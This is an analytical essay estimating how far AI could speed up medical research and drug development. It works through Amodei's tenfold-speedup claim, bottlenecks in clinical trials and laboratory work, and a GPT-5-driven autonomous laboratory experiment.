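# How many lives AI-accelerated medicine could save, and what limits the number

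## The claim of a tenfold speedup, and the path from idea to patient

Drug development, the process of turning an idea about a disease into a treatment that doctors can prescribe, usually takes more than a decade, and most candidate drugs fail. Researchers already use artificial intelligence for parts of the work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins or sorting through possible molecules. Several heads of AI companies expect future systems to do nearly all the thinking in biomedical research and so bring cures forward by decades. The size of that gain matters outside medicine too, because some philosophers and AI developers weigh the lives it would save against the chance that advanced AI causes a catastrophe.

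The best-known estimate comes from Dario Amodei, a biophysicist by training who runs the AI company Anthropic. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that powerful AI would advance biology and medicine as much in 5 to 10 years as human researchers alone would have in 50 to 100. He calls the result the "compressed 21st century".

### What the claim covers

The prediction can be expressed as a speedup factor, S, the number of years of medical progress, at the pace expected without AI, that the world makes in one calendar year. Fifty years of progress in five, or a hundred in ten, gives S = 10. The predicted ranges allow values from 5 (fifty years in ten) to 20 (a hundred in five). Amodei guesses "at least" tenfold. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of a hundred years in one. His main reason for expecting a large speedup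 is that a few new tools and techniques drive most progress in biology, and more talent would find them faster.

Amodei starts counting when "powerful AI" arrives, which he defines as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology. It can use whatever a person working at a computer can use, including text, video and the internet. It can complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks on its own, asking for clarification when needed. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer, or direct people who carry out experiments. Its developer can run millions of copies at once, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He is describing a workforce of researchers, which is very different from the prediction software that drug companies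 mostly use today.

By the end of the 5 to 10 years, Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease. New cancer cases and cancer deaths would both fall by perhaps 95 percent or more. Doctors could prevent Alzheimer's disease and prevent or cure most genetic disease, and they would have better treatments for heart disease, diabetes and autoimmune illness. He thinks most mental illness could be cured as well. His boldest prediction is a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years. Amodei says he used no rigorous method to make the list and that it "will almost certainly prove wrong in the details". He also notes that even if researchers doubled the lifespan, they might not be able to confirm it within the period.

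Two items on the list rely heavily on past trends. Amodei writes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 percent a year for the last few decades. At that pace, the rate would fall by 87 percent in a hundred years, and a 95 percent cut would take nearly 150 years. Part of the past decline came from people smoking less, which faster drug research would not repeat. Amodei also points out that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 over the 20th century, so another doubling would be "on trend". But that gain came mostly from preventing deaths in childhood, and another doubling would require slowing ageing, which no drug has yet been shown to do in people.

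### How the claim has changed since 2024

Amodei has repeated the prediction many times. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said that biology could advance by a century within a decade or less if "we really get this A.I. stuff right", according to Observer's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Believes A.I. Could Double Human Lifespans* (2025). He added that the physical world and human institutions would slow progress the most, and that new drugs would still need clinical trials. A year later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated his definition of powerful AI word for word and said it could arrive in as little as one to two years but might take considerably longer.

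Anthropic staff have described nearer-term uses more modestly. In Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026), Jonah Cool, who leads the company's life-sciences partnerships, says AI agents could take over the slow analysis, coordination and experimental chores that hold laboratories back. Amodei told the health news site STAT in July 2026 that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He attributed this to the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them and the infrastructure around science. In August he restated the tenfold figure in a post on X, and he expected early signs of progress within months, according to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses*.

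Amodei made the latest and strongest version of the claim in a video for investors released on November 10, 2026. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade, as Financial Express' *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’* reported. The 5 to 10 years in the 2024 essay started with the arrival of powerful AI, but the decade in the video starts from its release, which leaves out the slow end of the original range unless powerful AI is already here. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares on the Nasdaq at the time, so he had a commercial reason to be optimistic. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has gone further on one point and suggested that AI could shrink a decade of drug discovery to weeks.

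Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such predictions "complete BS" in NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?*. He said Vertex had evaluated around 50 AI companies across 10,000 compounds, and none had independently produced a working drug. That is fair evidence about the tools of the past few years, but much weaker evidence about a system that meets Amodei's definition, since no drug company has had one to test.

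### From target to patient

A medicine usually begins with a target, most often a protein that plays a part in a disease and that a drug might block or activate. For hepatitis C, a virus that can destroy the liver over decades, one target was the enzyme the virus uses to copy its genes. Researchers first check in cells, tissue and animals that the target matters. They then screen thousands of compounds, pick those that act on it and adjust the chemistry until they have a candidate molecule. Further laboratory and animal studies test whether the candidate is safe and effective and how the body handles it. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, estimates in its 2024 report *Harnessing AI to Accelerate Innovation in the Biopharmaceutical Industry* that these steps take five to six years in total.

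Three phases of trials in people follow, and then a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the evidence. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the American industry's trade association, measured these stages for drugs in development between 2011 and 2020. The table combines BIO's averages with ITIF's figure for the early work.

| Stage | What it establishes | Average length | Share that pass |
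|---|---|---|---|
| Target, candidate molecule, animal tests | Whether a molecule is worth trying in people | 5–6 years | Varies widely |
| Phase I | Safety and dose, in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II | First evidence of benefit, in patients | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III | Confirmation, in large groups | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Whether the benefits outweigh the harms | 1.3 years | 91% |
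| Phase I to approval | | 10.5 years | 7.9% |

The usual rule of thumb, that one in ten drugs entering trials wins approval, is therefore a little high, since 7.9 percent is about one in 13. Of every 13 drugs that enter Phase I, six or seven reach Phase II, about two reach Phase III, and about one is approved. Phase II has the lowest pass rate because it is the first real test of whether the idea about the disease holds in patients. If researchers could double that pass rate by choosing better targets, approvals would double too, even if no trial got shorter.

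Other published averages for the time in trials are lower. OpenAI, in its case for AI in biomedicine, gives nearly 7.5 years for clinical trials. In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* gave 7 to 8 years as the typical time for a drug candidate to pass through the FDA or its European counterpart. For the entire process, NDTV Profit gives 10 to 12 years, while ITIF's two figures add up to about 16. The estimates probably differ partly because they start and stop at different points and include different drugs. The baseline matters for any claimed speedup because a 16-year process leaves much more time to save than a 10-year one.

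Development times for individual drugs also vary widely around the average. Sofosbuvir, which blocks a hepatitis C enzyme, went from its first tests in people in 2010 to FDA approval at the end of 2013. Its trials could be short because it worked in the great majority of patients and a blood test twelve weeks after the last dose showed whether the virus was gone.

Manufacture and delivery have no standard length. A company has to produce the drug at scale, often starting before approval. Doctors then have to diagnose the people who need it, and someone has to pay for it.

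### Faster research, faster medical progress and fewer deaths

Arguments about AI and medicine often confuse three quantities. Faster research means more discoveries and more candidate drugs per year. Faster medical progress, which is what S measures, means that treatments that work reach patients at a higher rate. Fewer deaths means that people are alive at a given date who would otherwise have died. Amodei starts with faster research, in the form of a tenfold rise in the rate of major discoveries. He infers from this a century of progress in "biology and medicine", and from that a 95 percent fall in cancer deaths, but each inference needs separate support.

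Past spending gives reason to doubt that more research leads smoothly to more treatments. Drug companies' research spending in the United States rose from $2 billion in 1980 to $96 billion in 2023, far faster than inflation, but ITIF finds no significant matching rise in the number of new drugs launched. Success rates in trials fell and development took longer. Spending is a poor measure of talent, and Amodei could reply that the industry bought more of the same kind of research. Still, the pattern fits the premise of *AI After Drug Development* that the search for candidates is not what holds up new treatments. *AI After Drug Development* is an interview in the magazine Asterisk with Abhishaike Mahajan, who works at a startup that applies AI to cancer therapies. Amodei partly agrees, warning in his June 2026 essay that without reform a flood of AI-designed candidates will "jam or overload"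 the regulatory system.

The lag, L, is the time between the arrival of powerful AI and the first patients who benefit from the faster research. At today's average pace, even a successful drug that entered Phase I on the day powerful AI arrived would be approved ten and a half years later, after Amodei's window had closed. His prediction therefore depends on much faster trials as well as faster discovery, and he argues that a drug with a large effect could get through in about a year.

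A simple formula shows what the lag costs. Suppose medicine moves at its ordinary pace during the lag and at S times that pace afterwards. After T calendar years it has made

L + S × (T − L)

years of progress. With S = 10 and no lag, ten calendar years bring 100 years of progress, the top of Amodei's range. A lag of five years reduces that to 55, and a lag of eight years to 28. The speedup factor is the same in all three cases.

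Faster medical progress also doesn't reduce deaths proportionally. Some advances save no lives, and Amodei's own list includes control over weight, physical appearance and reproduction. Even a lifesaving treatment helps only the people who receive it. Amodei's father died of hepatitis C, and within four years, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, the disease went from about 50 percent fatal to 95 percent curable. Slightly faster research would probably have saved him. Yet the World Health Organization estimated that about 240,000 people worldwide still died of hepatitis C in 2022, more than eight years after the approval of sofosbuvir, a drug used to cure it. People saved from one disease can also still die of another, so new medicine postpones most of the deaths it averts.

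### Why the figure matters

These numbers matter for deciding how fast to build advanced AI. In September 2026 Amodei said that slowing down for "even an extra year or two", if developers used the time to make AI safer, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, as PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026). But by the formula above, a one-year delay would mean S − 1 fewer years of medical progress at any date after the lag has ended. That is nine years if S is 10, and one year if S is 2.

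Some advocates of speed go further and argue that the medical gains would justify accepting some chance of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has modelled this trade-off for people now alive, using a break-even risk, the highest probability of extinction at which launching AI would still raise their average life expectancy. Someone who expects AI to double the human lifespan will calculate a far higher break-even risk than someone who expects it to add two or three years.

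## How fast and slow steps combine

When AI speeds up some steps of a process and leaves others alone, the slow steps soon take up most of the remaining time. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, express this as a formula for the length of a research project:

total time = compressible time / acceleration factor + non-compressible time

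Compressible time is time spent on work that a faster or more capable worker could finish sooner, such as reading papers, analysing data or preparing samples. Biology or physics sets the length of non-compressible time. Cells divide at their own rate, and a study of how patients are doing three months after treatment takes at least three months. The acceleration factor describes only one kind of work, so AI could read papers 100 times faster than people while S stayed at 2 for medicine as a whole.

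### A three-year project

The researchers, from the Medical University of Vienna, consider a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. Cognitive work, such as forming hypotheses, designing experiments and writing up results, takes 24 months. Laboratory work takes the other 12, and 3 of those months are fixed.

With AI close to today's, they assume that cognitive and laboratory work both go twice as fast. The project then takes 24/2 + 9/2 + 3 = 19.5 months, a speedup of 1.8. They also imagine a future system that does expert-level research with little or no supervision, making cognitive work 100 times faster and laboratory work 25 times faster. The project then takes 24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 3.6 months, a speedup of 10. The three fixed months, originally 8 percent of the project, now make up 83 percent of it.

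| Length of the project in months | Laboratory work at today's speed | Laboratory work 2× faster | Laboratory work 25× faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive work at today's speed | 36 | 31.5 | 27.4 |
| Cognitive work 2× faster | 24 | 19.5 | 15.4 |
| Cognitive work 100× faster | 12.2 | 7.7 | 3.6 |

If an AI did all the thinking 100 times faster but people did the laboratory work at their usual speed, the project would still take 12.2 months, about a third of the original time. Finishing much sooner would also require faster laboratory work.

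The tenfold speedup depends heavily on the assumption that three months are fixed. In that case, even infinitely fast thinking and robots could not raise the speedup above 12. If six months were fixed, the same future system would need about 6.5 months, a speedup of 5.6. If all twelve months of laboratory work were fixed, the speedup would be just under 3. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore expect projects that rely on living animals to gain less than projects in cells or on computers.

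### How well founded the factors are

To choose the factors, the Vienna researchers searched for studies from the five years to March 2025 that reported how much AI or automation sped up a research task. They extracted 20 values from 16 publications, with 8 values for cognitive work and 12 for physical work. Most values were either below 3 or very high, meaning above 10 for physical tasks and above 50 for cognitive ones. The team took its factor of 2 from the low group and its factors of 25 and 100 from the high group, and considers these choices conservative.

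The evidence for 100 is thin. Only three of the eight cognitive values are above 3, and all three come from work a computer can do from start to finish. In one case, an AI agent took 5 minutes to find which genes were more active in one set of samples than in another, compared with the 10 to 12 hours that two university facilities gave for such a job. Hebenstreit and colleagues themselves warn that speeding up a task is different from shortening a project, that some of the gains from robots come from running many samples at once, and that studies with impressive results are more likely to be published. The factors are best read as results from tasks that suit AI.

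The team then asked eight senior biomedical researchers to test the factors against a project each had led, from the first idea to publication in a leading journal. The researchers were asked to assume that everyone involved, including ethics committees and journal editors, had the most capable AI. Seven of the eight thought a factor of 25 for running experiments was too high. One pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another had to wait three months to see the effect of a treatment.

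The researchers were just as doubtful that AI could speed up some of the thinking 100-fold. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought that was too high, as did seven of eight for generating hypotheses. Amodei expects AI to surpass the best scientists at both tasks. The researchers were more open to a large speedup of paperwork, and half found a factor of 100 plausible for writing up results.

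Eight people are too few to settle the matter, and the team asked them only whether each factor was too high or too low, so their answers do not provide a better number. One expected to be wrong about most predictions. The times they reported for their own projects are more useful. Those projects took 72 months on average, twice as long as the hypothetical project, including about 20 months to run experiments and 14 to publish the results. If experiments kept their present speed and everything else went 100 times faster, the average project would take about 20 months, a speedup of 3.5. If publishing also kept its present speed, the speedup would be about 2.

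### The same sum for a drug

Turning a published finding into a treatment takes many more years. By the estimates in the previous section, a drug takes about 5.5 years of work before trials and 10.5 years from Phase I to approval, or 16 years in total. If AI made the work before trials ten times faster and changed nothing afterwards, the total would fall to 0.55 + 10.5 = 11.05 years, a speedup of 16 / 11.05 = 1.45. Even if the early work took no time, the speedup would be only 16 / 10.5 = 1.52.

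Computer designers call this kind of ceiling Amdahl's law. If AI can speed up a fraction f of the work, the whole process can go at most 1 / (1 − f) times faster. For the drug, f is 5.5 / 16, or 34 percent. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy applies the law to other fields with rough guesses for f. His guess is perhaps 90 percent for pure mathematics, which would allow a speedup of 10 times, and 30 percent for commercial aviation, which would allow 1.4 times. He notes that these shares may change once AI is good enough to remove a bottleneck that looked permanent.

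Halving the time spent on trials and review, with no change to the early work, would speed up the whole path by a factor of 1.49, slightly more than if only the early work became ten times faster. For a drug to arrive ten times sooner, the whole path would have to take 1.6 years. If the early work took 0.55 years, about one year would remain for all the trials and the regulator's review, roughly what Amodei expects for a drug with a large effect.

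### Amodei's case for a factor of ten

Amodei accepts that slow steps limit progress. He borrows an idea from economics, the marginal return, which is what one more unit of something adds when everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. He thinks people should ask the same about intelligence, and he lists five things that limit what it can do:

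- The outside world moves at its own speed, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can.
- Laws, habits and institutions constrain what anyone can do, including the legal requirements on clinical trials.
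- Physical laws set absolute limits.

In biology, he expects the main limits to be slow experiments, poor data and complexity, with human constraints also mattering once trials begin. He expects many of these limits to loosen over time. For example, AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

His argument for a tenfold speedup starts from the estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries account for more than half of all progress. They are usually tools or techniques for measuring or changing living things, such as cheap genome sequencing, CRISPR gene editing, and CAR-T, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer.

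He then argues that the supply of talent limits how often such discoveries happen. The same researchers often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could also have been made much earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realize that it could edit genes. Successful projects were also often small, and few people had thought them promising, so money alone does not explain their success.

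Finally, he thinks that many of the discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another, so millions of AI researchers could pursue hundreds of them at the same time. He also believes that the rest of biology and medicine mostly follows from such discoveries, so making ten times as many would mean roughly ten times the progress.

That last step greatly affects the result. If major discoveries account for exactly half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, ten times as many discoveries give 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times the progress, which is near the bottom of his predicted range. To get ten times the progress, the other half has to speed up as well.

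The evidence about talent is suggestive but weaker than it looks. CRISPR seems easy to find in hindsight, but it is hard to know how many equally odd facts about bacteria would have led nowhere. Amodei also notes that many discoveries waited for years because other scientists would not support them, as with mRNA vaccines. Better ideas would not have removed that obstacle, though cheap AI researchers might need less support. His view that most discoveries are independent comes mainly from his experience as a biologist.

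### Parallel work and the one-time delay

The formula for a single project doesn't account for many projects running side by side. A university that admits ten times as many students still needs four years to graduate the first larger class, but after that it graduates ten times as many students every year.

The same holds for drugs. Suppose that, from the day powerful AI arrives, ten times as many good candidates start development, and each takes 11 years to reach approval. Patients would see no difference for the first 11 years, and then ten times as many new drugs would arrive each year. In the formula from the previous section, the lag L is 11 years and S is 10. Medicine would make ten years of progress in the first ten calendar years, and 11 + 10 × 9 = 101 years of progress in the first twenty.

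Long trials need not lower the eventual speedup, but they delay the gain until after Amodei's ten years. If trials took one year and the work before them took about half a year, the first ten calendar years would bring about 86 years of progress.

The distinction also explains why Amodei can imagine a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but doubt a hundred years in one. Some experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them after learning from the results, so almost nothing arrives in the first year. Once the first results arrive, more parallel work can increase progress almost without limit.

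Parallel work has this effect only if the projects do not need one another's results and there are enough laboratories, money and patients for all of them. New candidates could crowd the trials and cause shortages.

### When each trial needs the last one's result

CAR-T is on Amodei's list of major discoveries, but it reached patients through a series of steps that depended on one another, as Ruxandra Teslo describes in *Clinic-in-the-Loop* (2026). Teslo co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, which works for more and faster trials.

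The first CAR-T treatments entered human testing in the mid-2000s. The engineered cells killed cancer cells very well in the laboratory, but they soon faded in patients. Researchers tracked the cells in the blood of small groups of patients, usually fewer than ten, and found that they did recognise the cancer. They probably faded because immune cells need a second activating signal to keep working, and the early designs supplied only one. In 2011 a group at the University of Pennsylvania reported results from a new design with both signals. The cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and persisted for months. In 2013 the same group reported success in two children with an aggressive leukaemia, and a larger trial led to FDA approval in 2017.

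That makes roughly four rounds of learning in about twelve years, or three years a round. More researchers could not have run the rounds at the same time, because each round relied on results from the one before. The number of rounds that fit into Amodei's window therefore depends on how long each one takes.

| Length of one round | Full rounds in ten years | Time needed for four rounds |
|---|---|---|
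| 1 year | 10 | 4 years |
| 3 years | 3 | 12 years |
| 6 years | 1 | 24 years |

Amodei expects new treatments to need "a few tries". Three tries in a row fit easily into his 5 to 10 years if each takes one year, but they take nine years if each takes three, and 18 if each takes six. With six-year tries, a hundred teams working on the same disease would produce a hundred results in the first ten years, but each team could use the others' results at most once in that time.

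AI can speed up such a chain by shortening each round and by making some rounds unnecessary. If it cut a CAR-T-like path from four rounds to two, and each round from three years to one, the path would shrink from twelve years to two, a sixfold speedup. Cutting the number of rounds alone would give a twofold speedup, and shortening each round alone a threefold one.

Some rounds could probably have been skipped. Immunologists had known for decades that these cells need a second signal, so an AI that knew the whole literature might have included it in the first design. Other results were surprises. Even the researchers who had built the cells did not expect the patient in the 2011 report to respond so strongly to a very low dose, less than a hundredth of the dose in a trial of the older design.

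Testing many designs at once can also replace successive rounds of testing, but the number of designs needed rises steeply. Suppose a treatment needs four changes, each with ten plausible options, and only tests in patients can show which option is right. Researchers could settle one change per round by testing ten designs each time, 40 in all. To finish in one round, they would have to test all 10,000 combinations. If AI could narrow each choice to two options, they would have to test only 16. Parallel trials can therefore replace few serial ones unless AI predicts well what will happen in people.

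*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Teslo, 2026) responds to an interview in which Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designed better drugs. Teslo argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its length, because even a trial of an excellent drug has to enrol patients and wait for the drug's effects to appear. She adds that AI now learns mostly from cells and animals and needs much more data from people to choose drugs well. Those data come from trials, so she concludes that trials, as the slowest step, limit how fast the cycle of testing drugs and improving the AI can run.

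Amodei has a good answer to part of this. When a drug works very well, researchers need fewer patients to show it, and the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but she doubts that this helps with most diseases. Her distinction between trials for learning and trials for confirmation also partly supports him, because small learning trials, like the early CAR-T studies, can finish fairly quickly. Three one-year learning rounds, followed by an average Phase III trial and review, would take about 7.6 years. With three-year rounds, the total would be 13.6 years.

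### Whether scientists could absorb the extra output

Even if AI produced ten times as many results, people would still have to understand, trust and act on them. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked their eight researchers to rate twelve possible limits on speed. The scientific community's ability to assimilate new tools was the only one that all eight rated at least moderate. Four called it major and two crucial.

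Some critics argue that more output could even slow science down. Researchers can read only a small share of what their colleagues publish. If AI multiplied the number of papers, researchers might stick to well-known work and miss new ideas, or build on errors that nobody had caught. One of the eight researchers recalled spending 12 months of experiments optimising the wrong thing, and said that an AI laboratory running day and night could waste money faster than people do.

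Much of the present delay, however, is waiting. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite one study in which peer review took 17 weeks. Another found that reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. AI could do much of the reviewing and cut the wait if journals and scientists trusted it. Amodei's AI researchers would also read one another's work, so the next experiment could begin before people had absorbed every result.

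Amodei's argument also depends on a small number of important discoveries. Researchers could easily keep up with reading about ten a year instead of one. Using them would be harder, because each new technique takes training and equipment, and laboratories would have to change their methods far more often than they do now. Amodei thinks the pace he describes is probably close to the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence.

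Suppose AI produces ten times as many promising results, but people can follow up only twice as many. If they choose at random, progress doubles. If AI also helps them pick the best fifth, progress more than doubles. Progress would fall below today's pace only if the extra results made people choose much worse than they do now, or took up time they now spend on following up results. The survey is evidence that researchers expect a limit of this kind, but it doesn't show whether people could follow up twice as many results or twenty times as many.

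## Laboratory experiments

In the Vienna group's hypothetical three-year project, only three of the twelve months of laboratory work were fixed, and a tenfold speedup required the other nine to go 25 times faster. Whether that is realistic depends on what takes up the time in the laboratory. Researchers wait for cells to grow and animals to age, but they also wait for deliveries, free machines and the only colleague who knows how to make a procedure work.

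### What sets the pace

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei's 2024 essay, McCarty argues that the speed of experiments is probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because it limits how many ideas researchers can test. The first three durations in the table are McCarty's, and the mouse figures are typical of laboratory strains.

| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| The gut bacterium *E. coli* divides | 20 minutes |
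| Human cells in a dish divide | about 1 day |
| Copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells (cloning) | up to 1 week |
| One generation of mice, from mating to offspring that can breed | 9–11 weeks |
| A mouse grows old | 18–24 months |

Growing a thousand cells into a million takes about ten divisions, which is under four hours for *E. coli* and ten days for human cells. Researchers who want mice with both copies of a gene altered usually need to breed two generations, so they wait four to five months before the experiment begins. Studies of ageing take longer still, because the mice must then grow old.

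Alzheimer's develops over decades in people, so researchers use mice with altered genes that develop some of its features within months. This shortens experiments, but a mouse that gets a disease artificially fast may be a poorer guide to what happens in patients.

Different methods can avoid some of this waiting. The salt-marsh bacterium *Vibrio natriegens* doubles every 9.4 minutes, less than half the time *E. coli* takes. McCarty thinks that faster-growing bacteria, or cloning without living cells, could shorten many experiments by a day or two. Amodei hopes for a larger change of the same kind, with AI finding ways to learn from cells what now requires animals. Whole animals are much harder to replace, because researchers use them when they need to see how organs affect one another.

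Supply problems also cause delays. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated protein-engineering project that took six months, including shipping delays, compared with the usual 6 to 12. The team that ran it thought better planning could have cut the time to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks. If they were right, the biological steps required at most two weeks of the six months.

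Materials also cost money. McCarty puts the price of custom DNA at about $0.10 per letter, down from $20 in 2000 but no lower than in 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, which cost about $300. Testing a thousand proteins of that length would cost $300,000 in DNA alone, however quickly an AI designed them.

### Skill that nobody has written down

Written instructions leave out much of what makes an experiment work. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who heads the research organisation FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his London laboratory. It took six months to find that a chemical was leaching from a rubber gasket and interfering with the reaction. A robot that followed the protocol perfectly would also have failed, unless it could notice an oily film that should not have been there.

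*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could make up for a lack of laboratory experience. In the study, 153 people with little laboratory background had eight weeks to work through biology procedures without a teacher. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other half had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance.

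So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The result may not apply to experienced researchers, who already have the manual skills, or to the much stronger models of late 2026. But it is evidence against assuming that models with good scores on written biology tests will also help people in the lab, since Hong and colleagues chose the models for those scores.

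### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory combines robots with a program that chooses the next experiment. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a basic cycle, which in practice runs like this:

1. The program builds a picture of what the results so far suggest.
2. It selects the next experiments, usually the ones most likely to improve the result or settle an uncertainty.
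3. Software translates them into instructions for the machines.
4. Robots mix, heat, move and measure the samples.
5. The measurements go back to the program, and the cycle starts again.

Most of these laboratories have used statistical methods for the second step, and newer ones add language models. That makes mistakes more serious, because a wrong command can damage equipment or waste scarce materials. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* cites examples from both chemistry and protein design, but any one laboratory usually has a small range. Even a highly integrated laboratory may be able to perform only a narrow set of physical tasks, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out.

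A large recent experiment in biology connected GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to the robots of Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company with a cloud laboratory that customers control over the internet. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues tried to make a standard green-glowing protein as cheaply as possible with a cell-free method, in which the protein-making machinery works in a liquid outside living cells. The right mixture is hard to find because the liquid contains dozens of ingredients that affect one another.

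GPT-5 designed plates with 384 tiny wells, enough to test 78 mixtures four times each. A program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then mixed the ingredients, kept them warm for about 20 hours and measured how brightly each well glowed. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures. The cheapest one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the $698 that Jewett's group at Stanford had reported in 2025, and it yielded 27 percent more protein per litre. Only two of 480 plates had serious design errors, including one in which every well contained just two sugars.

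Ginkgo's staff still wrote the robots' procedures, prepared and loaded the ingredients, bought new ones that GPT-5 suggested and fixed solutions that clumped. After the third round they also switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract. In the fourth round GPT-5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the Stanford group's paper. Results improved sharply in that round, but so many things had changed at once that nobody can say how much of the gain came from GPT-5.

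OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that its result covers only one protein and one production system. When the team tried one of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six appeared in amounts a standard laboratory test could detect.

The robots tested GPT-5's mixtures but not its explanations for the results. In the last round, mixtures with a cheap additive called spermidine made about twice as much protein as those without it. GPT-5 attributed this to spermidine stabilising the protein-making machinery, which Smith and colleagues found plausible but in need of further experiments. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns of a general problem in which an AI runs a correct procedure and gets a real measurement but attaches an unsupported explanation to it. An unsupported explanation hardly matters when the goal is a cheaper mixture, but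 it matters a lot for a drug because researchers often rely on the explanation when they choose the next target.

### More samples or a faster answer

The last three rounds at Ginkgo took two months, or about 20 days each. GPT-5 needed about an hour per round to analyse the data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The reaction took another 20 hours, so together they took up less than 5 percent of the round. The rest of the time probably went on preparing ingredients, running dozens of plates and changing the set-up.

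A smarter model could not have shortened such a round much, unless it also organised the laboratory better. Better organisation could have saved a lot of time, since six 21-hour rounds run back to back would take less than six days. If each round had required a new generation of mice, the six rounds would have taken at least a year, even with perfect robots.

Sources also differ on how long the project took. Scientific American gives two months for all 36,000 tests, whereas Smith and colleagues give six months for the whole project and two for the last three rounds. The comparison with the Stanford group is about cost, and no human team tried to match the $422 in the same time, so the experiment doesn't provide a speedup factor.

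OpenAI says autonomous laboratories can run thousands of reactions in the time a human team might run dozens. That is roughly a hundredfold gain in throughput, the number of samples a laboratory can process in a given time, but each reaction still takes 20 hours. Hebenstreit and colleagues warn that published speedups often mix the two up. Their review includes these examples:

| Task | Usual time | Time with automation | Reported speedup |
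|---|---|---|---|
| Making a set of 20 chemical compounds | 120 hours | 72 hours | 1.7 |
| Running 688 chemistry experiments | about 344 days | 8 days | about 40 |
| Generating publishable data at a cloud laboratory | 3 months | 24 hours | 90 |
| Publishing a study, at the same cloud laboratory | 1.96 years | 1 year | 2 |

The machine ran the 688 experiments in eight days, 16 at a time, so each of the 43 batches took about four and a half hours. The baseline was half a day for one experiment by hand. If that means half a working day, a single experiment was no faster on the machine. The fortyfold gain came from running 16 experiments at once and from running through the night, which gives about three times the hours of a normal working day.

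The cloud laboratory's figures come from the company's own internal data. The company reports a 90-fold speedup in producing data, but only a twofold speedup in time to publication. Even the twofold speedup is hard to explain by the data step alone, because that step shrank from three months to one day, while the reported time to publication fell by almost a year. Customers may have repeated the step several times. They may also have differed from other researchers, for example by having more money.

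Automated laboratories can also save time by choosing experiments better. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, measure this with another acceleration factor:

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the algorithm needs

In a review of studies that used algorithms to choose experiments, almost all from materials science and chemistry, the median advantage over the reference method was sixfold. The advantage tended to be larger when an experiment had more variables, which is encouraging for biology. But the most common reference method was picking experiments at random, and few studies compared the algorithm with a human expert, so the advantage over a good scientist is probably less than sixfold.

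Running fewer experiments also doesn't always give a faster answer. Suppose random choice needs 60 experiments and the algorithm needs 10, and each takes 20 hours. In a laboratory that can run only one at a time, the algorithm cuts the work from 50 days to about eight. In a laboratory that can run all 60 at once, random choice gives the answer after 20 hours. An algorithm that waits for each result before choosing the next experiment would take about eight days there too, although it would use a sixth of the materials. Most real systems choose experiments in batches, as GPT-5 did, so the time they save falls between these two cases.

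Higher throughput still helps medical progress, because labs can run unrelated projects side by side and a large batch of experiments can sometimes replace a later round. But a project doesn't get shorter in proportion to the gain in throughput.

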